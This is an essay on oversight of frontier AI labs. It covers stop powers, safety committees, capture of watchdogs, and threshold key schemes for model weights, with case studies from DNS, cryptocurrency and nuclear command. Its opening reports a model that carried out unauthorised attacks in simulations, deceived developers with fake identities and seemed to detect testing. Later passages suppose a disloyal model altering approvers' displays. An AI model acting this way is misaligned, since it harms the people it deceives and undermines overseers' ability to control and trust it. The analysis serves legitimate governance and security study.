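Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, illustrates the last row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, includes alignment tests by the institute. Twenty-five days later, the institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In some simulations it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the institute still found it concerning. The model was already on sale by then, and the institute could only publish its findings.

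Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to turn evaluators into supervisors like those in banking. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay, and can go from asking questions to giving orders. They propose that labs pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to place a team in each lab. If the lab did not resolve a concern by a deadline, the team could take it to the board and then to the independent body.

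The team could also block training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of AI agents outside a sealed test environment. A contract would be enough to begin with. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their own clearing house inspect them and suspend those that failed inspection.

A supervisor with these powers might still not use them. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many lesser measures, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor would be similarly reluctant, and there is less agreement about what danger looks like in AI. It would also depend on the lab for much of its information, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede.

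### A test for the power to say no

Because any lab can announce a safety committee, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for evidence that someone can actually stop a model. To pass, a lab has to name a person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and publish a number that others can check. It also has to show that someone has used the stop or tested it in front of independent observers, or admit that this has never happened.

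OpenAI's committee meets some of these requirements. It has had the power to delay releases since September 2024 and has made two formal requests, though these cover only part of its work. The "many other times" Kolter mentions may matter more, because Rosenbacke and colleagues care most about how many decisions changed after a challenge, but nobody has published a count. The two requests also count as uses of the committee's power to stop a release. They are weak evidence, though, because outsiders know so little about them and there is no public sign that anyone has tested the power on a model already running inside the company.

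The committee does worst on the test's requirement for a named person. Kolter chairs it, but the test doesn't accept a committee or a title as an answer, and OpenAI announced Astra's release in the name of the whole company. If Astra causes a disaster, the public will not know who judged its safeguards sufficient.

Anthropic's pause of November 2026 does better on every count. Amodei put his name to it, gave the date, set a delay of at least six weeks and held back the training. Yet he can also lift the pause, and no outsider can make him keep it. Passing the test shows that somebody can stop a model, but not that this person is independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues separately ask who outside the lab checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree.

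Naming one person also tells an attacker whom to threaten and tempts a lab to blame that person for a failure that many people shared. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the names of those who objected confidential and judge the decision-maker on the evidence available at the time. These measures would reduce unfair blame more than the risk of threats, since the decision-maker's name would still be public.

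### How a lab could capture its watchdogs

The simplest way to influence a safety committee is to appoint its members. The foundation's board controls the committee, and in November 2025 every committee member except Kolter sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. The chief executive had even more influence over the Safety Advisory Group, a lower-level body. The board relied on this group to tell it when to overrule the chief executive, but Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found that OpenAI's leaders appointed the group and only consulted the board. The group's membership changed every year, and its members had no protection against removal.

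Money can have the same effect without anyone giving an order. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while Enron paid it millions. Labs pay their own safety staff, often partly in shares that a long delay could make less valuable. Directors may also have business interests. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Both men help oversee the committee, though neither tie proves bias.

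A lab can also capture a committee by controlling what it learns. OpenAI's leaders brief its safety committee before a major release. The memorandum entitles Kolter to the information the company's board receives, but that is little help if executives mislead the board too. Members also meet the safety teams, so executives are not their only source. But the members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

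The foundation could provide a few technical staff who work only for the committee, to repeat important tests and read the records of internal use. The company must give the foundation the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee still has no such staff, the foundation's directors are at least partly responsible.

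Fear of dismissal can silence the employees who are first to notice problems. The three researchers wrote that their sudden firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that conduct which had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. They deny leaking to the press and say their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. This is their side of a dispute, and a lab must be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets. But even if OpenAI had good reasons, employees who do not know them may keep quiet, and the committee would then hear less, however much formal power it had.

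### Protecting safety staff from the chief executive

Caputo would protect safety staff in roughly the way American law has protected the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president cannot remove them without cause, and the Fed has its own income. At a lab, the board would approve appointments to the safety teams, restrict dismissals and set aside money for them that does not depend on the company's growth. The teams would report directly to the board.

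Caputo accepts that protecting staff in this way would slow the lab down. Protected staff can obstruct good decisions as well as bad ones, and the money spent on them cannot go to useful products. Caputo still thinks the protection is worthwhile because a lab's commercial aims can diverge from the public interest. Requiring the staff's consent before a dangerous release adds delay, but giving them the right to pause a model does not, and a protected engineer may well stop a model sooner than one who fears for their job.

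Losing knowledge is the more serious drawback. Safety researchers learn about problems by working next to the people who build the models. If a lab puts them in a separate department with its own budget, colleagues may start to treat them as inspectors and tell them less. The three dismissed researchers made the related argument that safety work depends on close, trusting contact with colleagues and outside experts. However, the Safety Advisory Group's yearly turnover was already wasting experience that longer terms would preserve.

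A lab can avoid most of this loss by keeping safety researchers in the research teams and protecting their jobs. Managers could direct their daily work but could not dismiss them or cut their pay without the consent of a body like Kolter's committee. If the company suspected someone of a leak, it could suspend their access at once and let the committee decide whether to dismiss them. Under this arrangement, OpenAI would have had to explain its reasons to Kolter and Christiano before firing the three researchers in October.

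## Splitting control among several key holders

A safety committee's veto works only as long as the company's staff obey it. A lab can also build the veto into its computers, so that nobody can copy the weights or open a guardrail-free model until several people agree. The usual design is a k-of-n rule, which requires approval from at least k of the n key holders. Under a three-of-five rule, any three holders can also block an order by refusing, because only two are left to approve it. In general, blocking an order takes n − k + 1 refusals.

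Ordinary locks are a poor way to split control among many key holders. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. Each of the 462 possible groups of five would need its own lock that none of its members could open, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir, a cryptographer, proposed using numbers instead of metal keys.

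### How to split a secret

Suppose a lab has locked a file with the secret number 7 and wants any two of three holders to be able to open it. The lab picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the two to define a line, f(x) = 7 + 3x. It does the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each holder gets the value of the line at one point, called a share:

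- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its value at zero, which is the secret. Holders 1 and 2 have the values 10 and 2, one step apart. The change is −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so one step back from 10 gives 7. Holders 1 and 3 have the values 10 and 5, two steps apart. The change is −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so one step back from 10 again gives 7. Holders 2 and 3 have the values 2 and 5, one step apart. The change is 3, so two steps back from 2 gives −4, which equals 7 modulo 11.

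One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line has the value 10 at the first point, but a secret of 4 with a slope of 6 would fit that, as would a secret of 0 with a slope of 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since the lab chose the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely, and a faster computer would not help. A real encryption key is a number with dozens of digits, so the lab would replace 11 with a larger prime. To require three holders instead of two, it would add an x² term with another random coefficient, because it takes three points to determine the curve.

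The lab can also replace the shares without changing the secret. For example, the line f(x) = 7 + 5x keeps 7 as the secret but changes the holders' shares to 1, 6 and 0. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would combine 10 with 6 and get 3 instead of 7. Replacing shares is useful when a holder leaves, because the lab cannot make a former employee forget a share. The remaining holders must destroy their old shares, because any two of those still reveal the secret.

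Shamir also showed how to give senior people more shares. In one example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque, and its president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. The president can then sign alone, so a lab that copied this arrangement would again let its chief executive act alone.

### Secrets, signatures and approvals

Splitting a key protects weights in storage, but the protection weakens when the holders combine their shares to use it, because one machine then briefly contains the whole key. Shamir's cheque-signing device makes a temporary copy of the key and then destroys it, so the company has to trust the device to do that. Whoever split the key also knew it. Once the holders have unlocked a model and it is running, they cannot stop it by withdrawing their shares.

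Requiring several signatures avoids some of these problems. Each holder keeps their own complete signing key, and the machine acts only when the same order carries enough valid signatures, such as an order to copy a particular model to a particular data centre. Nobody has to assemble a secret, and the lab has a record of who agreed to what. The weak point is the machine that counts the signatures, because someone who can rewrite its software can skip the count.

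Most companies use a simpler system, in which software holds one employee's request until a colleague approves it. This may involve no special cryptography, so an administrator might be able to override it. RAND, a US research organisation, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the software may have a feature that forces a change through without approval, or that an employee may be able to reach the files without using the software.

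### The trade-off for five holders

Suppose that in a crisis each of five holders has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control and a 20% chance of being unreachable, and that each holder's failures are independent of the others'. These figures are invented and are more pessimistic than those in the earlier example.

If c is the chance of capturing one holder and u the chance that one is unreachable, the binomial formulas are:

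P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) × cⁱ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding the terms from i = k to i = n

P(paralysis) = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − u)ⁱ × uⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding the terms from i = 0 to i = k − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. With a threshold of three, for example, the attacker succeeds with three, four or five holders, and the chance of that is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86%.

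| Holders who must agree | Chance of capture | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.67% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Raising the number of key holders who must agree from one to three removes nearly all of the risk of capture, and the lab can still act in about 94% of crises. Raising it from three to five reduces the risk by less than one further percentage point and leaves the lab unable to act in two out of three crises. Requiring five might still be acceptable for handing over the weights, which is seldom urgent, but it would be a terrible rule for stopping a model.

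The figures in the paralysis column are also too low, because they leave out holders who answer the phone but refuse to cooperate. An attacker who has captured too few holders to use the model can still tell them to refuse. If every captured holder refuses, the chance of paralysis rises to about 14% with a threshold of three and 81% with a threshold of five.

If holders fail independently, adding more of them seems to reduce the risk of both capture and paralysis. When any five of nine must agree, the chance of capture falls to 0.09% and the chance of paralysis to 2.0%. On these figures a lab should keep adding holders, but such low figures depend on that independence.

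### When the holders fail together

If there is also a 5% chance that one event captures all the holders at once, the chance of capture with a threshold of three out of five becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%, nearly seven times the earlier figure. Requiring all five holders lowers it only to 5.0%, and requiring five out of nine lowers it to 5.1%. No threshold or number of holders can get it below 5%. Halving the shared risk would lower it to about 3.3% under the original three-of-five rule. For a lab that already has five holders, making them more independent reduces the risk of capture more than adding another four.

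Deception alone can produce a common-cause failure. RAND points out that spies can pretend to be anyone and fit their story to the listener's beliefs. They could tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that doing them a favour will slow it down. The same story might work on three holders who share that worry, without any of them knowing they had helped an attacker. Force can also reach many people at once. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, according to RAND, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted.

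Holders can also be absent at the same time. If there is a 5% chance that a single event, such as a network failure or a company retreat, makes all five unreachable, the chance that too few are available to meet a threshold of three rises from 5.8% to 10.5%.

Engineers already allow for shared flaws when they choose equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for protecting models against the most capable states. Where data travels between two sites, it requires at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that one supplier's flaw does not expose everything. A lab could choose its key holders on the same principle. The draft also quotes advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating the people who approve each other's requests, which makes collusion harder.

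AI reviewers could introduce a new way for several approvals to fail at once. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. That is reasonable for routine work, but if a lab later let AI systems approve access to weights, two approvals might come from copies of the same model, and a flaw or hidden loyalty in that model would affect both.

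### Different thresholds for stopping and restarting

A lab could let any one of its five holders stop the model. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance each month of doing so wrongly, through error or malice. The chance of at least one wrongful stop is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, in a month and about 70% in a year. If a stop required two holders, both would have to act wrongly in the same month, and the monthly chance would fall to 0.4%. The chance that fewer than two holders are reachable is only 0.67%, so a threshold of two looks better on these figures.

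A holder has to recognise the danger as well as answer the phone. If each reachable holder has an even chance of being convinced by the early evidence, each holder has a 40% chance of acting, and the chance that nobody stops a dangerous model is about 8%. If two holders must act, the chance of failure rises to 34%. The first signs of danger are often ambiguous, and one engineer may be the only person looking at them, so letting any one holder stop the model is worth a wrongful stop about every ten months if the lab can easily reverse it. NIST likewise advises organisations to consider the risk of two-person rules when public safety depends on an immediate response.

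Restarting the model should require more holders than stopping it. If one holder could restart it, anyone who disliked a stop could cancel it within minutes, and an attacker would have a 41% chance of controlling at least one holder. With a threshold of three, the attacker's chance of controlling enough holders falls to 0.86% if the holders are independent. The lab also has more time to gather holders for a restart. If each has a 5% chance of being out of reach for three days, too few would be available to meet a four-of-five rule only 2.3% of the time. Requiring all five would be a mistake, because one stubborn or captured holder could then keep the model off for good.

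One malicious holder could stop the model again after every restart. The lab could suspend that person's power to stop it alone until the other holders have reviewed the case, as long as a suspension needs as many votes as a restart. Otherwise a chief executive could suspend a holder who had stopped the model for good reason.

### What labs do about access to weights

Anthropic calls its arrangement two-party control. According to its May 2025 report, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who has taken over one employee's account therefore still needs a second person to authorise access. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* had recommended this approach to the whole industry in 2023. It described a system in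 which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and everyone has to ask a coworker for it, and argued that even small labs could manage this.

In the same May 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls as remaining work. Its security standard at the time also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covered. This category included anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights and anyone able to request temporary access. Two-party control hinders such people, but Anthropic did not claim that its security as a whole would stop them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained this standard.

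RAND's recommendations go further. They define five levels of security, and the rules about approval begin in earnest at the third.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Rules on approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Several people, including a key executive, approve each full copy of the weights; at least two approve changes to sensitive code |
| 4 | Most operations by leading states | At least 24 hours pass before a change to the code that controls access takes effect; no one or two people can reach the machines without further approval |
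| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone; nobody can recover a lost key |

The 24-hour wait guards against common-cause failure. Without it, someone who had broken into several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it while those employees slept. The rule against recovering lost keys removes a back door, but it also makes the data unrecoverable if the key is lost. Shamir's method works well with this rule because a lab that splits its key among five people and requires three can lose two shares without losing the model.

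The levels also limit how many people have access. At level 3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights and no more than 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Its experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Requiring approval to copy the weights is pointless if researchers can take them out piece by piece. RAND therefore suggests capping how much data can leave the machines, for example at one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. But fifty people could do it in 20 months, or in two if a usable version were a tenth of the size, so RAND advises setting the limits with a large margin.

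Labs have not said publicly which level they meet. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 or moving firmly into level 3. If so, some may not require several people to approve each copy. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for level 5 in 2028 or 2029. Their March 2026 draft would require two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, one of them a custodian with the highest internal clearance.

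All of these rules were designed mainly to protect a lab from thieves and spies. RAND's requirement for a senior executive and the draft's for a custodian make the approvers more competent or trustworthy, but not more independent of the company. If the chief executive wants a copy of the weights for a bad purpose, the people who approve it may all report to him. RAND acknowledges this problem once, at level 4, where it says staff should have clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

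### What an approved user can still do

A key controls who can use a model, but doesn't by itself control what an authorised user asks the model to do. Three key holders might give a researcher access to a guardrail-free model to test its hacking skills. The researcher could then tell it to break into a bank without needing any further approval from them. RAND describes a sealed device that would run a model without ever letting anyone extract its weights. It rates the device as far more secure than its other options, but adds that "it does not protect against abuse of legitimate APIs", the channels through which people normally send requests. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also separates the two problems. It lists preventing theft of the company's models under security, and preventing dangerous use, including "within Anthropic itself", under safeguards.

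OpenAI authorised the hacking tests that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face, and a panel of key holders would probably have approved them too, since testing a model's abilities is a normal part of safety work.

Key holders cannot approve every request, because a busy model may get thousands a minute. They can approve a purpose, a time limit and a list of permitted tools, and the system can end the session when the time runs out or the user tries to use anything else. Thiergart and colleagues would ban live coding on the machines that hold the weights and allow only code that reviewers have tested and signed. Holders could then block some misuse in advance. Advance review works better for retraining a model, where holders can inspect the code and the data, than for a conversation, where a harmful request may look much like a legitimate one. For conversations, the lab still depends on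 guardrails, monitoring and logs that the user cannot edit.

Splitting the keys also does not protect what people know. According to a later RAND report on protecting the research insights behind AI models, these insights exist in documents and in people's heads, and can leak through conversation. A departing team might be unable to take the weights but able to train a similar model elsewhere.

### Who should hold the keys

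No one group of people has the knowledge, the speed and the independence that a key holder needs.

| Holder | Strength | Speed | What could capture them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Know the model and the staff | Minutes to hours | The chief executive, or the value of their shares |
| Directors | Have legal authority over the company | Hours to days | Misleading briefings from management |
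| Outside trustees | Have no financial stake | Days, unless they are on call | Whoever selects and advises them |
| Officials | Have intelligence and vetting powers | Hours if on duty, otherwise longer | Orders from the head of government |
| Foreign partners | Are outside the home government's reach | Hours, and awake at different times | Their own government's interests |

A panel of only executives can act quickly but offers little protection against their boss. Directors and trustees are more independent, but without their own technical advisers they would approve requests they can't assess.

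Thiergart and colleagues admit that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to keep out foreign agents. Officials could help as key holders because a government can do that vetting. But a government can also replace several officials in a day, so two keys held by the same government provide little more protection than one. A foreign partner is the hardest holder for a domestic leader to threaten, but it might withhold consent to gain a commercial or military advantage, and secrecy laws may prevent the lab from explaining why it needs the key. It therefore makes more sense to ask a foreign partner to approve a rare and irreversible act than to involve one in daily use.

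The best answer is probably a mixed group with a rule about who must be in the majority. Suppose three of five holders are executives and two are outsiders, and the 5% shared risk affects only the executives. Under a plain three-of-five rule, the executives can act without the outsiders, so the chance of capture is still 5.8%. Requiring at least one outsider among the three lowers that chance to 1.7%, while the chance of paralysis rises only from 5.8% to 7.8%. A machine that counts signatures can easily enforce this requirement. The benefit disappears if the executives choose the outsiders, or if one government can give orders to all five holders.

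Some of these groups already have written vetoes, such as the one Anthropic's board and trust hold over certain risk reports, but these work only if employees obey them. If the directors and trustees also held keys, an employee willing to ignore the policy still could not unlock the model without their keys.

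## How shared keys have performed in practice

AI labs have described their rules for approving access to model weights, but have published almost nothing about how those rules work under pressure. Better evidence comes from outside AI. The managers of the internet's address system, a society of cryptologists, two cryptocurrency businesses and the US military have all required several people to approve a critical act, and much of what went wrong is public.

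### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. Digital signatures let software check that nobody has forged the answer, and trust in those signatures depends on a single root key. Anyone who obtained the key could make forgeries look genuine. If nobody could use it, the checks would eventually fail.

IANA, the body that manages the key, keeps it inside sealed devices. Under IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8*, activating a device takes three of seven Crypto Officers, who must come from separate organisations. They cannot be affiliated with ICANN, the non-profit to which IANA belongs, or with two companies involved in running the root. Each officer keeps a physical key to a deposit box containing a smart card. The cards are in one safe and the devices in another, and two more people must open the safes,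 according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. The group normally meets every three months to sign the working keys for the next quarter, following a published script on a live video stream.

Seven other people hold cards that can unlock a backup after a disaster, and recovery takes five of them, as BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* explains. These people don't attend the regular ceremonies, but IANA sometimes calls one of them in to check that the card still works.

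In February 2020 a broken safe forced ICANN to postpone a root key signing ceremony. Staff found the fault during maintenance the day before, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). They could have moved the ceremony to a complete duplicate site in Virginia, which *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) mentioned as a fallback. Instead they worked on the safe from Friday morning, had it open by Saturday afternoon, and planned to start the ceremony two hours later, about three days late. Internet users did not notice the delay, because ICANN signs the working keys a quarter in advance and the existing ones were valid until the start of April.

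Estimating how many officers would answer the phone would not have revealed this risk, because every officer depended on the same safe. A lab could tolerate a three-day fault in its system for handing over weights, but not in its system for stopping a model. The lab needs a second way to stop the model that shares no equipment with the first, and staff need to test both.

Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. Without another ceremony, signature checks would have begun to fail in July, Domain Incite (2020) reported. ICANN moved the April ceremony from Virginia to California, where it had staff. The staff considered drilling open three deposit boxes, but after the trouble with the safe they preferred to get the officers' keys, according to The Register (2020). Four officers sent their keys, and employees stood in for the officers, as Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified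 DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes. ICANN planned to sign nine months' worth of working keys instead of three, so the next ceremony could wait until early 2021.

The rule still required three cards, but employees of one organisation now had access to all of them. This was a reasonable risk for the root key, because the ceremony followed a public script and outsiders could check the signatures afterwards. If outside holders sent their keys to an AI lab in the same way, its executives could copy the weights without the holders' consent. A lab should therefore choose substitute holders in advance, and an outsider's substitute should be another outsider.

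The arrangement has lasted. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* listed the 62nd ceremony for August 2026.

### A lost key in a cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the results of its 2025 election. It used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots, and gave each of three trustees one part of the key to the result. Decryption required all three trustees, so that no two could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes.

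Members voted for seven posts from 17 October to 16 November. One trustee, the Google researcher Moti Yung, could not supply his part because he had lost his key. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement that Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*. Nobody could recover the votes, so the association held the election again from 21 November to 20 December, according to IACR (2025). Yung resigned as a trustee. The association wrote a procedure for looking after keys and lowered the threshold to two of three, heise online's *WTF* reported. Its board page now lists officers whose terms began in 2026, so the second vote evidently produced a result.

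The new rule gave up the protection against collusion that the association had originally wanted. Readers of *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) pointed out that two trustees could now collude, and one proposed having five trustees and requiring three of them. A rule that requires k of n keys still works if n − k keys are lost, and it resists collusion by up to k − 1 holders.

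| Rule | Keys it can lose | Colluders it can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Root key, normal use: 3 of 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Root key, recovery: 5 of 7 | 2 | 4 |
| IACR's first vote: 3 of 3 | 0 | 2 |
| IACR's second vote: 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The reader's proposal: 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |

The reader's proposal keeps the original protection against collusion and allows for two lost keys, at the price of finding two more trustees.

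The association lost a month, but a lab could lose the model itself if it required every holder's key to decrypt the weights and followed RAND's strictest advice, which rules out recovering lost keys. The holders would need to prove regularly that they still have working keys, as IANA's recovery holders sometimes do. A test can reveal a lost key while the lab still has an unlocked copy of the model and can issue new keys.

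### One company with almost enough keys

Ronin, the network behind the online game Axie Infinity, had a "bridge" that held users' money while they moved it between two cryptocurrency systems. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions. The game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine.

A fifth key belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a flood of users, Axie DAO let the company sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022). In March 2022 hackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and obtained all five signatures. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) estimates that they took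 cryptocurrency worth about $600 million. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

The hackers needed control of five of the nine validators, but compromising Sky Mavis and any one other validator would have been enough. Axie DAO had already let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. To judge how well its rule resists capture, a lab should therefore count the independent organisations holding keys rather than the keys themselves. It should also make every temporary permission expire automatically, as Anthropic says it does for access to weights.

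Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind or got stuck. That choice helped make it easier for an attacker to take control. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight, which meant that any two stuck validators could block a withdrawal. It also planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100, which would help only if the new ones were independent of the company and of each other.

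Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It found out when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether, the currency the hackers had stolen. A lab might take much longer to notice stolen weights, since the original file would still be there and no customer would complain. Once Sky Mavis knew, it halted the bridge the same day and kept it closed for about three months of repairs and audits. Halting the bridge was a good use of stop power, but it came too late to prevent the loss. The company promised to repay its users, but repayment could not make up for a lab's stolen weights.

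### Three signers and one false screen

Hackers tricked authorised signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, into using their own keys to hand over about $1.5 billion. At least three people had to approve any transfer from the company's offline store. On 21 February 2025 the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives signed what looked like a routine transfer between accounts, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). The hackers had altered the third-party software that displayed the request, so the signatures gave the hackers control of the account. Half an hour later the chief financial officer phoned Zhou to say the money was gone. The FBI blamed North Korea for this theft too, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

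The signers had a chance to catch the deception, though checking the transaction would have been difficult. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, said they had approved it without checking its full details on their separate signing devices. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) point out that a person could not easily read the underlying data, and that Bybit had previously approved a legitimate transaction of a similar form. They think a simpler system, built only for the transfers Bybit needed, might have shown the signers something they could understand.

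Ten more signers would probably have approved the Bybit transfer too, because they would have relied on the same misleading screen. A lab can guard against this kind of failure only if at least one key holder gets the facts from a separate source. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends previewing where a transaction will send the money, checking the transaction outside the usual screen, and delaying large withdrawals.

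A lab could do much the same with an order to copy weights. The order would name the model and its destination in plain words, and one holder would use a separate system to check the destination and the model's digital fingerprint. A day's delay would give the holders time to discover any deception. The separate system matters even more if the lab's own models write its internal software, because a disloyal model might be able to change what the holders see. An order to stop a model shouldn't have to wait for these checks.

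### Two people to launch a missile, one to order it

Under the US military's two-person rule, nobody may work alone on a nuclear weapon, and the two officers of a missile crew must act together to launch. Since the 1960s the weapons have also had locks that prevent unauthorised use, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. These measures protect against a rogue officer, but they don't restrain the president, who alone can order a launch.

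In an emergency the president would confer with military leaders, choose a response and prove his or her identity with codes from a card. The president doesn't need anyone's agreement. Officers must obey a legal order from the proper authority, and the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

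The US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began partly as a check on the military. Knight-Boyle (2025) writes in *All the King's Weapons* that an army general drafted the 1945 directive to bomb Hiroshima, and that the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved it. President Truman had little part in it. Knight-Boyle argues that this exclusion was probably a major reason Truman took control of nuclear use that August. The National Security Council put the president's authority in writing in 1948.

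The main argument for letting the US president order a nuclear launch alone is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Once the military has detected and assessed the attack, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. If a launch needed a second official's consent, and that official was dead or out of reach, the United States might fail to respond. An enemy who expected this might be more willing to attack.

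A single holder can be unavailable too. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his nuclear launch codes for months while president. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his code card still in them, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish.

The case for involving a second official is strongest when the United States would be using nuclear weapons first. The president would then usually have more time, so that official could object to an order from a president who was ill, drunk or badly misinformed. The vice-president would be a better choice than the secretary of defence, because the president cannot dismiss the vice-president.

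Some critics also want more time for a decision to retaliate. They point out that US forces received false warnings of attack several times during the Cold War, and Dumbacher notes that enough weapons would survive a first strike to allow a later response. Supporters of the present system reply that the president can already choose to wait, and that keeping the option of a prompt launch strengthens deterrence. Allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage by non-nuclear means, which is a reason to keep the option of first use but not to leave the decision to one person.

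Reform has made little progress, although 61% of Americans in a 2023 poll were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2025 to restrict first use, but Dumbacher found that few colleagues had signed on, and he thought the bills were unlikely to advance. Bills that have not passed by January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse. In April 2026, a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had stopped Donald Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reported no corroborating evidence. The chairman has no formal power to veto a launch.

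The two-party control that labs use for model weights resembles the rule for missile crews, and both do little to restrain the person in charge. A chief executive also has a weaker claim than a president to act alone. A lab might need to use a model within minutes to defend against a cyberattack, but its key holders could approve that use beforehand. Otherwise, speed matters mostly for stopping a model, and a lab can let any one key holder do that alone.

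### When the holders have to judge

A root key ceremony takes place on a date everyone knows, and the officers know what the correct result looks like. They don't have to decide whether signing the keys is a good idea. The question for Bybit's signers, where the money would go, also had a definite answer. BTW Media notes that thresholds solve a narrow problem, which is preventing one stolen credential or one person's decision from being enough to authorize an action.

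The people who hold a model's controls may have to decide whether a model that behaved well in tests was hiding something, or whether strange network activity is an attack or a harmless experiment. Honest experts can disagree about the same records. OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Requiring more of the same staff to agree would not have helped if they had all read the evidence the same way.

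Disagreement also makes a captured key holder harder to detect. A Crypto Officer who refused to take part in a routine ceremony would have to explain why, but someone who blocks the shutdown of a dangerous model can say the evidence is still unclear. Colleagues may not be able to tell whether that person is being cautious or sabotaging the shutdown.

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the closest comparison, because a president might have to act on an ambiguous warning. People had to judge such warnings during the Cold War, and none of the false alarms led to a launch. But those cases are weak evidence on whether a president would decide better if a second official also had to agree.

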